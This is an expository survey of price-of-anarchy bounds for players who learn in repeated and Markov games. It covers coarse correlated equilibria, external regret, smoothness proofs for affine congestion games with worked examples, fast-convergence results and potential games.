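# Price of anarchy bounds for learning players in repeated and Markov games

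## How inefficiency is measured when players learn

In game theory, the price of anarchy measures how much a group loses when each member acts in their own interest. It is the group's total cost divided by the lowest total cost it could have reached under central coordination. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced it in 1999 for jobs choosing among parallel links, and researchers have since bounded it for road traffic, auctions, facility location and many other settings. The early bounds applied to players who had already reached an equilibrium. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have also studied players who learn by trial and error and may never reach one.

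### Games and their equilibria

A normal-form game consists of a set of players, each with a set of actions and a cost function. All players choose their actions simultaneously. The joint choice is s, the choices of everyone except player i are s₋ᵢ, and player i's cost is Cᵢ(s). The social cost C(s) is usually the sum of the players' costs. If players receive payoffs instead, the total is called welfare, W(s), and in an auction it includes the seller's revenue.

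A small example from Roughgarden's *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (2015) shows how the notions of equilibrium differ. Four players each choose one of six resources, numbered 0 to 5, and each player's cost is the number of players on the resource they chose.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent strategies, one per player, from which nobody gains by deviating alone. If the four players choose four different resources, each has a cost of 1 and cannot do better. This is a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody randomises, and its social cost of 4 is optimal. In a worse equilibrium, every player picks a resource uniformly at random. Each of a player's three opponents picks any given resource with probability 1/6, so the player's expected cost is 1 + 3/6 = 3/2 on every resource and deviating gains nothing. The expected social cost is 6.

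Correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann proposed in 1974, does not require players to randomize independently. A mediator draws a joint choice from a distribution that everybody knows and recommends to each player only their own part of that choice. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by doing something other than what the mediator recommends.

For a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) the condition is weaker, because players have to decide before the draw whether to follow the mediator or to commit to one fixed action. A distribution σ over joint choices is a CCE if

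E_σ[Cᵢ(s)] ≤ E_σ[Cᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ)] for every player i and every action a.

Suppose the mediator in Roughgarden's game puts two players on one resource and one on each of two others, always using either the three even-numbered resources or the three odd-numbered ones. A player told to use resource 2 can infer that the odd resources are empty. Moving to one of them would give a cost of 1, while obeying gives an expected cost of 3/2, so the distribution is not a correlated equilibrium. It is a CCE, because a player who must commit to a fixed resource before the draw also has an expected cost of 3/2, whichever resource they choose. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium and every correlated equilibrium is a CCE, but neither converse holds.

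### The ratio, and the set it ranges over

A price of anarchy is always relative to one of these sets. Nadav and Roughgarden, in *The Limits of Smoothness*, write it for any chosen set EQ of distributions as

PoA(EQ) = sup { E_σ[C(s)] / C(s*) : σ in EQ },

where s* is a joint choice with the lowest social cost. For payoffs the fraction turns over: the best possible welfare goes on top and the worst expected welfare in the set goes below. Either way 1 is best and larger is worse, and all ratios from here on follow that convention. Auction papers often use the inverse. Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, for instance, guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63 of the best welfare in a first-price auction for one item, which becomes a price of anarchy of at most e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58.

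Because the definition takes the worst member of the set, enlarging the set can raise the price but never lower it. In the six-resource game, the price is 1 over pure Nash equilibria and at least 3/2 over mixed ones. Extending the set to CCEs does not raise it further. Committing to a resource costs a player 1 plus the number of other players on it, which averages 1 + 3/6 over the six resources, so the CCE condition caps every player's expected cost at 3/2.

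In other games, the worst CCE can be much less efficient than the worst Nash equilibrium. Monnot and Piliouras, in *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games*, find that the ratio between the two is at most 2 when two players have two actions each, but is unbounded when one player has two actions and the other has three.

### Why players may not reach a Nash equilibrium

One reason to use a larger set, despite its worse guarantees, is computational. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) argues that this limit also applies to people and firms, because they too turn inputs into outputs by some procedure. The limit concerns the worst case, and particular families of games can be much easier.

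Players who reach an equilibrium may not stay there. Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008), in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, point out that a player in a mixed equilibrium is indifferent among the actions it mixes, so it has no selfish reason to stick to the exact probabilities that keep the other players at equilibrium. When a game has several equilibria, players may also prefer different ones. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, studied follow-the-regularized-leader, a large and popular family of learning rules. They proved that a Nash equilibrium can be stable and attracting under these rules only if every player has a unique best response there, which excludes every equilibrium in which a player randomises.

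Play may cycle instead. Hartline gives a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a loss −1, and a tie −6 to both players. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to randomise evenly, which gives each an average of (1 − 1 − 6)/3 = −2 a round. But if they start from rock against scissors and take turns switching to the best response to the other's current action, play cycles forever through the six outcomes that are not ties. Each player then averages 0 a round, which is better than the equilibrium.

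Convergence to Nash is still possible in principle. Monnot and Piliouras construct a protocol that has low regret against arbitrary opponents and also reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium when everybody uses it. But the players first have to try every joint action and signal their costs to one another, which takes time exponential in the size of the game. The protocol is not a very plausible description of drivers or bidders.

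### External regret

The alternative is to assume only that each player does about as well as some simple benchmark. Over T rounds with joint choices s¹, …, sᵀ, the external regret of player i is

Rᵢ(T) = Σₜ Cᵢ(sᵗ) − minₐ Σₜ Cᵢ(a, s₋ᵢᵗ),

the player's actual cost minus the cost of the best single action, with everyone else's actions left exactly as they were. A player has no regret if Rᵢ(T)/T goes to zero (or below) as T grows.

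Two players, Ann and Ben, each choose link A or link B. A player alone on a link has a delay of 1, and if they share a link, each has a delay of 2.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's link | A | B | A | A | B | |
| Ben's link | A | B | A | B | B | |
| Ann's cost | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Ann's cost if always on A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Ann's cost if always on B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

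Ann's best fixed action was A, so her regret is 9 − 7 = 2, or 0.4 per round. Ben's total cost was also 9 and would have been 7 if he had stayed on B, so his regret is also 2.

Simple algorithms keep regret low whatever the other players do, but they have to randomise. Against any deterministic rule, an adversary can give payoff 0 to the action the rule will choose and 1 to all the others. The rule then earns nothing, while some fixed action averages at least 1/2 per round. Exponential weights, a standard randomised method, gives higher probability to actions that have done better so far. With k actions, payoffs between 0 and h, and n rounds, Hartline's version has expected regret of at most 2h√(ln k / n) per round. For two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, that is about 0.017 after 10,000 rounds. The player needs to know what each of its own actions would have earned, but not the other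 players' payoffs. Other variants need only the payoff of the action the player took.

### From no regret to coarse correlated equilibrium

Low regret and the CCE condition are nearly the same inequality. Let D be the empirical distribution of play: pick one of the T rounds at random and return the joint choice made in it. For every player i and action a,

E_D[Cᵢ(s)] = (1/T) Σₜ Cᵢ(sᵗ)

≤ (1/T) Σₜ Cᵢ(a, s₋ᵢᵗ) + Rᵢ(T)/T

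= E_D[Cᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ)] + Rᵢ(T)/T.

The equalities follow from the definition of D, and the inequality follows from the definition of regret. If nobody has regret, the last term vanishes and D approaches the set of CCEs. Ann and Ben's five rounds form a CCE up to an error of 0.4.

The empirical distribution approaches the set but need not converge to any one point in it. Suppose Ann and Ben play (A, B) for 10 rounds, then (B, A) for 100, then (A, B) for 1,000, and so on. Both incur the minimum cost of 1 in every round, so neither ever has positive regret. Yet the share of rounds spent at (A, B) swings between roughly 91% and 9% forever. The actions can also keep changing while the empirical distribution settles, as in the rock-paper-scissors cycle, where the players average a payoff of 0 and any fixed action would have averaged −2.

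Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that play with no external regret reaches only coarse correlated equilibria, though writers often credit it with reaching correlated equilibria. The textbook chapter *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* explains that correlated equilibrium requires a stronger no-regret condition. In Hartline's formulation, this condition is no swap regret, which means that a player also would not have done better by replacing each action with some other action every time they played it.

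Blum and colleagues named this measure the price of total anarchy. It is the worst-case ratio of average social cost to the optimum over sequences in which every player has low regret. For Ann and Ben the ratio is (18/5)/2 = 1.8. The ratio for an exact CCE of their game is at most 3/2, and theirs is higher because they still have regret. Monnot and Piliouras prove the converse of the three-line argument by constructing, for any CCE, no-regret learners whose empirical distribution converges to it. In the long run, the price of total anarchy therefore equals the price of anarchy over CCEs.

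The price of anarchy for no-regret players is sometimes no worse than for Nash equilibria. Blum and colleagues consider k souvenir sellers who each choose a spot in a city every day, and n tourists who each buy from the first seller they meet. Welfare is the average daily sales of the worst-off seller, so the optimum is n/k. If one seller were absent, the other k − 1 would sell n/(k − 1) each on average, and the absent seller could get at least half of that by copying the spot of a random rival. A longer argument shows that some fixed spot would also have earned at least this much on average against the whole history of play. A seller without regret therefore averages at least n/(2k − 2) in the long run, whatever the others do. The price of anarchy is (2k − 2)/k, the same as for Nash equilibria. Many other bounds for Nash equilibria hold unchanged for coarse correlated equilibria (CCEs) when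 they are proved using what Roughgarden calls a smoothness inequality.

Blum and colleagues return to jobs on n parallel links and take the load of the fullest link as the social cost. The price of anarchy grows like log n / log log n over Nash equilibria, but at least like √n for no-regret play. For example, consider a CCE in which n jobs of size 1 use n links. In each round, √n random jobs go to one random link, and each other job gets its own link. A job is in the crowded group with probability 1/√n and then faces a load of √n, so its expected load is 2 − 1/√n. Always using the same link would give it an expected load of 2 − 1/n, which is slightly more. No job has regret, because regret depends only on a job's own average load, yet the fullest link carries √n jobs in every round and the optimum is 1.

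### When rounds have a past

So far each round has been a separate copy of the same game. In a repeated game, players still face the same stage game each round, but a strategy is a rule that maps the whole history of play to the next action. Players judge alternatives to the whole rule, so others can respond to a change. Ben's moves above are consistent with one such rule: start on A, then take whichever link Ann did not use last time. Under that rule, if Ann had always chosen B, Ben would have stayed on A and her cost would have been 5 instead of the 8 in the table. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) shows why external regret leaves out this effect by writing payoffs as functions of all past moves. The formula for external regret changes only the current move and keeps the past fixed, whereas policy regret also counts the other players' reactions.

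Rounds can also affect one another in ways other than through what players learn, which we call carryover. For example, a bidder who spends budget in one round has less for later rounds, and a router that fails to deliver a packet has to send it again. Abel, Martín Duque and colleagues (2025) observe in *Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems with Small Buffers* that price-of-anarchy results for learners generally assume independent rounds, and that research on games with carryover has mostly not been about the overall quality of the outcome.

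The general model of carryover is the Markov game, or stochastic game. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) uses a finite version, in which an episode starts in a random state and lasts H steps. At each step, all players see the state and act at once. The state and the joint action determine each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. A policy is a player's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the step number, while a history-dependent policy may use everything the player has seen in the episode. The value function Vᵢ(σ) is player i's expected total reward when the players follow the joint policy σ, and it can also be defined from a given starting state. A normal-form game is the special case with one state and one step. For Markov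 games, the optimum in the price of anarchy is the highest total value that any joint policy achieves.

Learners now play T episodes with joint policies σ¹, …, σᵀ, and regret needs a class Π of alternatives:

Regᵢ(T) = max over π in Π of Σₜ [ Vᵢ(π, σ₋ᵢᵗ) − Vᵢ(σᵗ) ].

The other players' policies respond to the states that π brings about within an episode, but what they learned does not change between episodes. Π could contain only the rules that take the same action in every state, all Markov policies, or all history-dependent policies.

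The difference arises even with one state and two steps. In an example from Foster and colleagues, player 1 earns 1/2 at the first step if the opponent plays action 1, and 1/2 at the second step if the two players' actions match. The opponent tosses a coin to choose its first action and then repeats it. A Markov policy can't use what happened at the first step, so it matches half the time and earns 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 on average. A player who remembers whether they earned a reward at the first step knows which action the opponent will repeat, and earns 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 on average. So a learner earning 1/2 has no regret against Markov policies but a regret of 1/4 per episode against history-dependent ones.

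Enlarging the comparison class Π can strengthen a price-of-anarchy bound, but it also makes no regret harder to achieve. With a richer class, fewer sequences of play count as no-regret, so the lowest welfare among them either rises or stays the same. However, Foster and colleagues prove that, under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee all players no regret at once against history-dependent policies in every Markov game.

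## Routing on a congested network: the bound that survives learning

Road traffic is the best-known setting in which the worst-case price of anarchy is no higher for learners than for players at equilibrium. The usual model is a congestion game, in which each player picks a subset of a shared set of resources, such as the network links that form a path from home to work. The delay cₑ(x) on resource e depends on its load x, the number of players using it. A player's cost is the sum of the delays on the resources they picked. Since xₑ players each incur the delay cₑ(xₑ), the social cost is C(s) = Σₑ xₑcₑ(xₑ).

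In this section the delays are affine, so cₑ(x) = aₑx + bₑ with aₑ and bₑ at least zero. The game is also atomic, meaning each player is one indivisible unit of traffic and adds 1 to the load on every edge they use.

In an example from a lecture by Roughgarden, two drivers travel between the same two towns. The upper road has a link with delay 2x, where x is the number of drivers on the link, and then one with delay 12. The lower road has a link with delay 5 and then one with delay 5x. With one driver on each road, the delays are 14 and 10, for a total of 24. If a link with zero delay connects the midpoint of the upper road to the midpoint of the lower one, the upper driver can take the 2x link, cross over and finish on the 5x link, for a delay of 2 + 10 = 12 instead of 14. That raises the lower driver's delay to 15, which the lower driver can reduce to 4 + 10 = 14 by taking the same route.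 Both drivers then have a delay of 14, and neither can gain by changing back. The total is 28, so the price of anarchy is 28/24 = 7/6.

Other networks have a higher price of anarchy than this, but with affine delays it never exceeds 5/2, however many players and links there are.

### The smoothness inequality

Roughgarden, who published a first version of the theory in 2009, calls a game (λ, μ)-smooth if every two outcomes s and s* satisfy

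Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s).

The left-hand side adds up the cost each player would have if they alone switched from s to their part of s*, while the others stayed at s. If λ and μ are small, the others' current choices can't do too much harm to a player who switches.

Now let s be a pure Nash equilibrium and s* an optimal outcome. Then

C(s) = Σᵢ Cᵢ(s)

≤ Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s).

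The first inequality holds because no player at equilibrium gains by deviating, and the second follows from smoothness. If μ < 1, moving the last term to the left gives C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s*). The robust price of anarchy is the smallest value of λ/(1 − μ) over all pairs (λ, μ) for which the game is smooth.

The only equilibrium property this proof uses is that player i does not gain by switching to s*ᵢ, an action that does not depend on s. A proof about Nash equilibria alone could use many other deviations, including ones chosen to suit the particular equilibrium, and might give a better constant, but it would not necessarily apply to learners.

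### Where 5/2 comes from

For affine delays, the smoothness inequality follows from a fact about whole numbers. For all non-negative integers y and z,

y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

To see why, multiply by 3 and collect terms, which leaves z² − 3yz + 5y² − 3y ≥ 0 to prove. If y = 0, the left-hand side is z². If y = 1, it is (z − 1)(z − 2), which is negative only strictly between 1 and 2, where there are no integers. If y is 2 or more, the left-hand side is smallest at z = 3y/2, where it equals y(11y/4 − 3), which is positive.

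Take any two outcomes s and s*, and let xₑ and x*ₑ be the loads on resource e. Exactly x*ₑ players have e in their part of s*. When one of them switches alone, the load they find on e is at most xₑ + 1, that is, everybody who was already there plus themselves. So

Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ Σₑ [aₑ(xₑ + 1) + bₑ]·x*ₑ.

Apply the integer inequality with y = x*ₑ and z = xₑ. The aₑ part of each term is then at most (5/3)aₑx*ₑ² + (1/3)aₑxₑ². The bₑ part is bₑx*ₑ, which is certainly at most (5/3)bₑx*ₑ + (1/3)bₑxₑ because bₑ is not negative. Summing over resources gives

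Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ (5/3)·C(s*) + (1/3)·C(s).

The game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, so the price of anarchy is at most (5/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 5/2. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, and independently Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein, proved this bound for pure Nash equilibria in 2005.

The values λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 are the best possible. When delay equals load, the case y = z = 1 requires λ + μ ≥ 2, and the case y = 1, z = 2 requires λ + 4μ ≥ 3. Both hold with equality at (5/3, 1/3). The pair (3/2, 1/2) satisfies both conditions too, but it gives a ratio of 3 instead of 5/2.

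### An example that reaches 5/2

The two equality cases also imply that, in a worst-case game, every resource should have load 1 at the optimum and load 1 or 2 at the bad equilibrium.

One example has three players, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and six resources h₀, h₁, h₂, g₀, g₁ and g₂, each with delay equal to its load. Player i has a short route {hᵢ, gᵢ} and a long route {hᵢ₋₁, hᵢ₊₁, gᵢ₊₁}, with indices taken modulo 3.

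If every player takes the short route, no two players share a resource, and each has a cost of 2. The total cost of 6 is optimal because every route has at least two resources and every used resource has a delay of at least 1.

If every player takes the long route, each h has two users and each g has one, so each player's cost is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. If player i switches to the short route, they join both other players on hᵢ and one of them on gᵢ, so their cost is still 3 + 2 = 5. Nobody gains by deviating, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Its total cost is 15, and 15/6 = 5/2.

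The bound is therefore tight even for pure equilibria, although the proof uses almost none of their properties. Roughgarden proves that this tightness extends beyond affine delays. For any set of non-negative, non-decreasing delay functions, the worst price of anarchy over pure Nash equilibria in congestion games with those delays equals the best bound that a smoothness inequality can give. For polynomial delays of degree d, this bound grows exponentially in d but does not depend on the size of the network.

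The requirement that bₑ ≥ 0 also matters, because any ratio of costs depends on where zero lies. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that the price of anarchy is unbounded if the coefficients may be negative, even if every delay is positive and increases with load. To see this in the example above, let the delay be x − b with b just below 1. The optimum now costs 2 − 2b per player. The long routes cost 5 − 3b each and switching would cost 5 − 2b, so they are still an equilibrium. At b = 0.9 the ratio is 2.3/0.2 = 11.5, and it goes to infinity as b approaches 1.

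### The same bound for learners

Suppose now that the players repeat the game for T rounds, with outcomes s¹, …, sᵀ, and are not necessarily at equilibrium in any of them. Let s* be an optimal outcome, and let

δᵢᵗ = Cᵢ(sᵗ) − Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢᵗ)

be the amount that player i would have saved in round t by playing s*ᵢ. At a Nash equilibrium this is never positive. In general it can have either sign, so the proof has to carry it along:

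C(sᵗ) = Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢᵗ) + Σᵢ δᵢᵗ ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(sᵗ) + Σᵢ δᵢᵗ.

Average over the T rounds and move the μ term to the left. For each player, what remains is Σₜ δᵢᵗ, the total saving from having played s*ᵢ in every round. Since s*ᵢ is one fixed action, this can't exceed the saving from the best fixed action, which is the external regret Rᵢ(T). Therefore

(1/T) Σₜ C(sᵗ) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s*) + Σᵢ Rᵢ(T) / (T(1 − μ)).

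If regret grows more slowly than T, the last term vanishes and the learners have the same guarantee as players at equilibrium. They don't need to know s*, use the same algorithm or converge.

In the three-player example, suppose that each player has a regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds. The average social cost is then at most

(5/2)·6 + 300/(10,000 · 2/3) = 15 + 0.045.

The figure of 15 cannot be improved, because players who take the long route in every round have zero regret. Learners may not end up there, however, since Piliouras and colleagues find that such worst-case equilibria are unstable under natural learning dynamics.

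The 0.045 depends on the learners' regret. Costs in this game range from 2 to 6, so the guarantee Hartline gives for exponential weights is an expected regret of at most about 666 per player after 10,000 rounds, which would make the bound 15 + 0.30.

The theorem also covers players whose regret never vanishes. If each player's average cost is at most 1 + ε times that of their best fixed action, the same steps bound the ratio by (1 + ε)λ/(1 − μ(1 + ε)). For affine delays this is 5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε), or about 2.89 when ε = 0.1. With these values of λ and μ, the argument gives no finite bound once ε reaches 2.

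In a related result, Roughgarden shows that, with affine delays, the cost at equilibrium is no higher than the optimal cost with two copies of every player. The same bound holds for the average cost of no-regret play. In the three-player game, doubling the players raises the optimal cost from 6 to 24, which is above the bad equilibrium's cost of 15.

### Three steps that can fail

The learning proof is short enough that one can see where a change to the setting would break it.

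The bound assumes that the players face the same game in each round, so C(s*) is constant and one action s*ᵢ is the right comparison in all T rounds. If a road closed halfway through, the optimal routes would change, and a driver could have low regret against every fixed route while doing much worse than the new optimum allows. Carryover between rounds causes a further difficulty, because the best outcome available today then depends on what the players did yesterday.

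It also measures each deviation with the other players' play held fixed. The quantity Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢᵗ) appears in the definition of external regret and the smoothness inequality, and the proof works by substituting one into the other. If the others would respond to player i's switch, as Ben's rule responded to Ann's moves, this quantity no longer measures what the switch would achieve.

Finally, the smoothness inequality has to hold at every outcome the learners might visit. An inequality that holds only at Nash equilibria would be enough for the equilibrium bound, but learners can spend most of their time at other outcomes.

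Some well-studied games fail on this last point. In network formation games, each player pays to build links and wants to be close to everybody else, and a disconnected network gives everyone an infinite cost. If one player switches to their part of the optimal network while the others keep their current links, the resulting network may well be disconnected. The left-hand side is then infinite, and no finite λ and μ satisfy the inequality. Researchers have still bounded the price of anarchy of pure equilibria in these games, using deviations that depend on the links the others have built.

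When each player picks one link from a common set of parallel links with affine delays, the price of anarchy over pure Nash equilibria drops to 4/3. A smoothness argument cannot prove this bound, because any bound it proves also holds for mixed equilibria. The mixed equilibrium in the earlier game with four players and six resources has a ratio of 3/2.

The bound depends only on the players' total regret, so one player's negative regret can offset another's positive regret. Nadav and Roughgarden showed that, for a given optimum s*, the best smoothness bound equals the worst ratio over all distributions in which the players' average regret is at most zero.

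### Small drivers and shared welfare

In non-atomic routing there is a continuous flow of traffic, and each driver is a negligible part of it. The derivation is the same except that a driver who switches to a new link no longer adds 1 to its load. With affine delays, it is enough that

x·x* ≤ x*² + x²/4,

which rearranges to (x* − x/2)² ≥ 0. The game is (1, 1/4)-smooth, so the price of anarchy is at most 1/(1 − 1/4) = 4/3. The extension to learners adds little here, because all coarse correlated equilibria of a non-atomic congestion game have the same cost.

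The bound still requires low regret. Piliouras and colleagues show that standard algorithms with large learning steps can make non-atomic traffic oscillate or become chaotic. With delays of degree p, the average delay can be 2ᵖ times the optimum. Two identical roads with delay xᵖ illustrate how this could happen. If all drivers use the same road and switch to the other every day, the road in use carries twice its optimal load, so its delay is 2ᵖ times as high. This does not contradict the theorem, because these drivers have large regret. A driver who stayed on one road would find it empty every other day and have half the average delay.

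Smoothness also works for payoffs. With Πᵢ for player i's payoff and W for welfare, the condition becomes

Σᵢ Πᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λ·W(s*) − μ·W(s),

and the price of anarchy is at most (1 + μ)/λ. The proof needs only that the payoffs add up to no more than W, so part of the welfare can go to somebody outside the game, such as customers.

Valid utility games are the standard example. For example, firms might choose where to open shops, with welfare depending on which locations have a shop. Adding a location never lowers welfare, but returns diminish, so a new shop contributes less when there are already more shops. Each firm earns at least what it adds to welfare.

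The proof that these games are (1, 1)-smooth starts from the current shops and adds the firms' optimal locations one firm at a time. Welfare ends up at W(s*) or more, so the increases sum to at least W(s*) − W(s). A firm that moves alone to its optimal locations adds them to a smaller set of shops, so by diminishing returns it raises welfare by at least as much as it did in the sequence. Its payoff is therefore at least the increase from its own step. Smoothness then implies that the price of anarchy is at most 2 and that, if the firms have no regret, average welfare is at least half the optimum in the long run.

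This guarantee holds even if some of the firms behave arbitrarily. As long as the rest have no regret, average welfare is at least half of what those no-regret firms could achieve on their own. Congestion games have no comparably simple result, because drivers who behave arbitrarily can slow traffic for everyone else.

### How quickly learners reach the bound

How fast the error term shrinks depends on total regret. With d actions per player, standard algorithms have regret of order √(T log d), so the error term shrinks like 1/√T. No algorithm can improve on this rate against an adversary. But the other players in a game are not adversaries, and their next moves are fairly predictable if they also use learning algorithms that adjust their strategies gradually.

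Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, exploit this with optimistic algorithms. Ordinary follow-the-regularized-leader picks the mixed strategy with the best total payoff so far, minus a penalty that keeps it from changing too abruptly. The optimistic version counts the latest round's payoffs twice, as a guess about the next round. Let uᵗ be the vector of payoffs that a player's actions would have earned in round t, and wᵗ the player's mixed strategy. The regret of an optimistic player is then at most

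α + β Σₜ ‖uᵗ − uᵗ⁻¹‖² − γ Σₜ ‖wᵗ − wᵗ⁻¹‖²,

where α, β and γ are constants that depend on the algorithm and its step size. Regret goes up when the player's payoffs are hard to predict and down when the player's own strategy moves.

In a game, these two effects can cancel because a player's payoffs change only when the other players change their strategies. Summed over n players, the positive terms are at most β(n − 1)² times the total squared movement, and the negative terms are γ times that total. If the step size is small enough that β(n − 1)² ≤ γ, total regret is at most αn however long the game lasts. The average welfare then approaches the smoothness bound at a rate of 1/T.

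For the three-player routing game, the result of Syrgkanis and colleagues limits total regret to about 33, using the usual entropy penalty and rescaling for costs between 2 and 6. After 10,000 rounds the bound would be 15 + 0.005, compared with 15 + 0.30 for exponential weights. An individual player's regret is harder to control. Their bound on it grows like T^(1/4) and uses a different step size.

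The catch is that after each round, a player must learn the expected payoff of every action, averaged over the other players' random choices. Real drivers would at best find out how long each route took that day. Foster, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in Games*, point out that computing these expectations is also intractable in general when there are many players.

A game with two players and two bins shows the gap between regret in expected costs and regret in realized costs. Each player chooses a bin and incurs a cost equal to the number of players in it. If both start by choosing evenly at random and observe expected costs, the bins always look equally good, so neither player ever changes strategy and their regret in expected costs is zero. But the costs they actually experience depend on which bins they randomly pick, and the resulting average regret is again of order 1/√T.

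Their own solution is to ask for slightly less. A player has low approximate regret if

(1 − ε) · (own total cost) ≤ (total cost of any fixed action) + A/ε,

where costs lie between 0 and 1 and A is small. Exponential weights already satisfies this with A = ln d and a learning rate of ε, without any optimism. Substituting the condition into the smoothness proof bounds the expected average cost by

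λ/(1 − μ − ε) · C(s*) + (n/T) · A / (ε(1 − μ − ε)).

For a fixed ε, the error term shrinks like n/T, whereas the optimistic algorithms' bound on total regret gives n²/T. The results also hold with high probability. Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm for players who, like drivers, see only the cost of the action they took. Its bound has log T in place of a constant A.

The faster rate comes with a slightly larger constant. With ε = 0.01, the ratio for affine routing goes from 2.5 to about 2.54. In the three-player game after 10,000 rounds, the bound is 15.23 + 0.19, which is worse than the 15 + 0.30 from the ordinary analysis. More rounds shrink the 0.19 but not the extra 0.23. To approach 2.5, ε must go to zero as T grows, and balancing the two errors brings back a rate of about 1/√T. So the faster rate holds for a ratio of 2.54, but these learners do not reach 2.5 any faster.

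These results all concern one game repeated many times. Foster and colleagues also allow turnover, where each player has a small probability of being replaced in every round. Their learners have to compete with sequences of actions that change occasionally, not just with one fixed action. *Meta-Learning in Games* (Harris, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2023) considers players who face a series of different games and repeat each one many times. These players use experience from earlier games to choose how to start the next, and the guarantees improve when the games are similar.

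### Nash equilibrium or better welfare

A constant bound on total regret is an upper bound, and total regret can be far below zero. For example, each player had a regret of −2 per round in the rock-paper-scissors cycle from the previous section. When regret is negative, the smoothness proof gives an average welfare strictly better than the robust price of anarchy guarantees.

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2022), in *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games*, use this to prove a dichotomy for optimistic mirror descent, a close relative of the optimistic algorithm above. For any accuracy γ > 0 (no longer the constant in the regret bound), and after a number of rounds of order 1/γ², one of two things has happened. Either the players' strategies in some round were a Nash equilibrium up to an error of order γ, or their average welfare was at least

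λ/(1 + μ) · W(s*) + γ²/(16η(1 + μ)),

where η is the learning rate.

The argument starts from the same regret bound, with a step size small enough that the negative movement terms outweigh the positive ones. A player whose strategy hardly changes from one round to the next must be close to a best response. So if play never comes near a Nash equilibrium, at least one player's strategy changes noticeably in every round. The negative terms then accumulate, and total regret falls in proportion to T.

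The guaranteed improvement is small, at 0.0025 per round with three players, η = 1/8, μ = 1, γ = 0.1 and payoffs between −1 and 1. The theorem also does not rule out a bad nearby equilibrium. If the three drivers start on their long routes, they are already at a Nash equilibrium, and its cost is exactly 5/2 times the optimum.

The dichotomy is most useful when the robust price of anarchy is close to 1. Welfare can't exceed the optimum, so the players have almost no room to beat the bound and must approach a Nash equilibrium instead. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) uses this to prove a convergence theorem. The theorem covers two-player constant-sum games, where every outcome has the same welfare, and certain games with many players, where inefficiency disappears as each player's influence becomes negligible. In the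 games with many players, it may guarantee only that almost all players are close to a best response.

Efficient equilibria do not guarantee that learning converges. Anagnostides and Sandholm give a three-player game in which every Nash equilibrium is optimal, yet optimistic gradient descent never gets close to one. To guarantee convergence, the efficiency has to follow from a smoothness inequality whose constants give a bound near 1. Smoothness with a worse bound is not enough by itself.

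They also address a weakness in the other half of the dichotomy. When welfare exceeds the bound, total regret is negative, but a single player may still have high regret and therefore a reason to abandon the algorithm. They address this with clairvoyant gradient descent, in which each player responds to the strategies the others are about to use rather than the ones they have just used. The players must find mutually consistent strategies in every round, which requires more coordination than ordinary learning. Under a generic condition on the game, average welfare is then above the smoothness bound, and play still converges to the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

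## Potential games: which equilibrium the learners reach

The smoothness bound has to hold for the worst equilibrium of a game, even if there is a much better one. In the three-driver game, for instance, the drivers are in equilibrium when they all take long routes, at a total cost of 15, and also when they all take short routes, at a total cost of 6. Which equilibrium they reach depends on how they learn. Researchers know most about this in potential games.

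A potential game has a single function Φ of the joint choice that records what each player gains or loses by moving alone. For costs, the condition is

Φ(s) − Φ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) = Cᵢ(s) − Cᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

for every outcome s, player i and alternative s′ᵢ. If a driver saves 3 minutes by changing route, Φ falls by 3, even if the change costs other drivers 10 minutes. Markov potential games extend the idea to games with states.

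Every congestion game has a potential, which Robert Rosenthal found in 1973. For each resource, it adds up the delays that the users would have met if they had arrived one at a time:

Φ(s) = Σₑ [cₑ(1) + cₑ(2) + … + cₑ(xₑ)].

Roughgarden (2009), in *Adfocs09 Roughgarden Lectures*, checks the condition link by link. A player who joins a link with xₑ users adds cₑ(xₑ + 1) to both their own delay and the sum, and a player who leaves a link with xₑ users removes cₑ(xₑ) from both.

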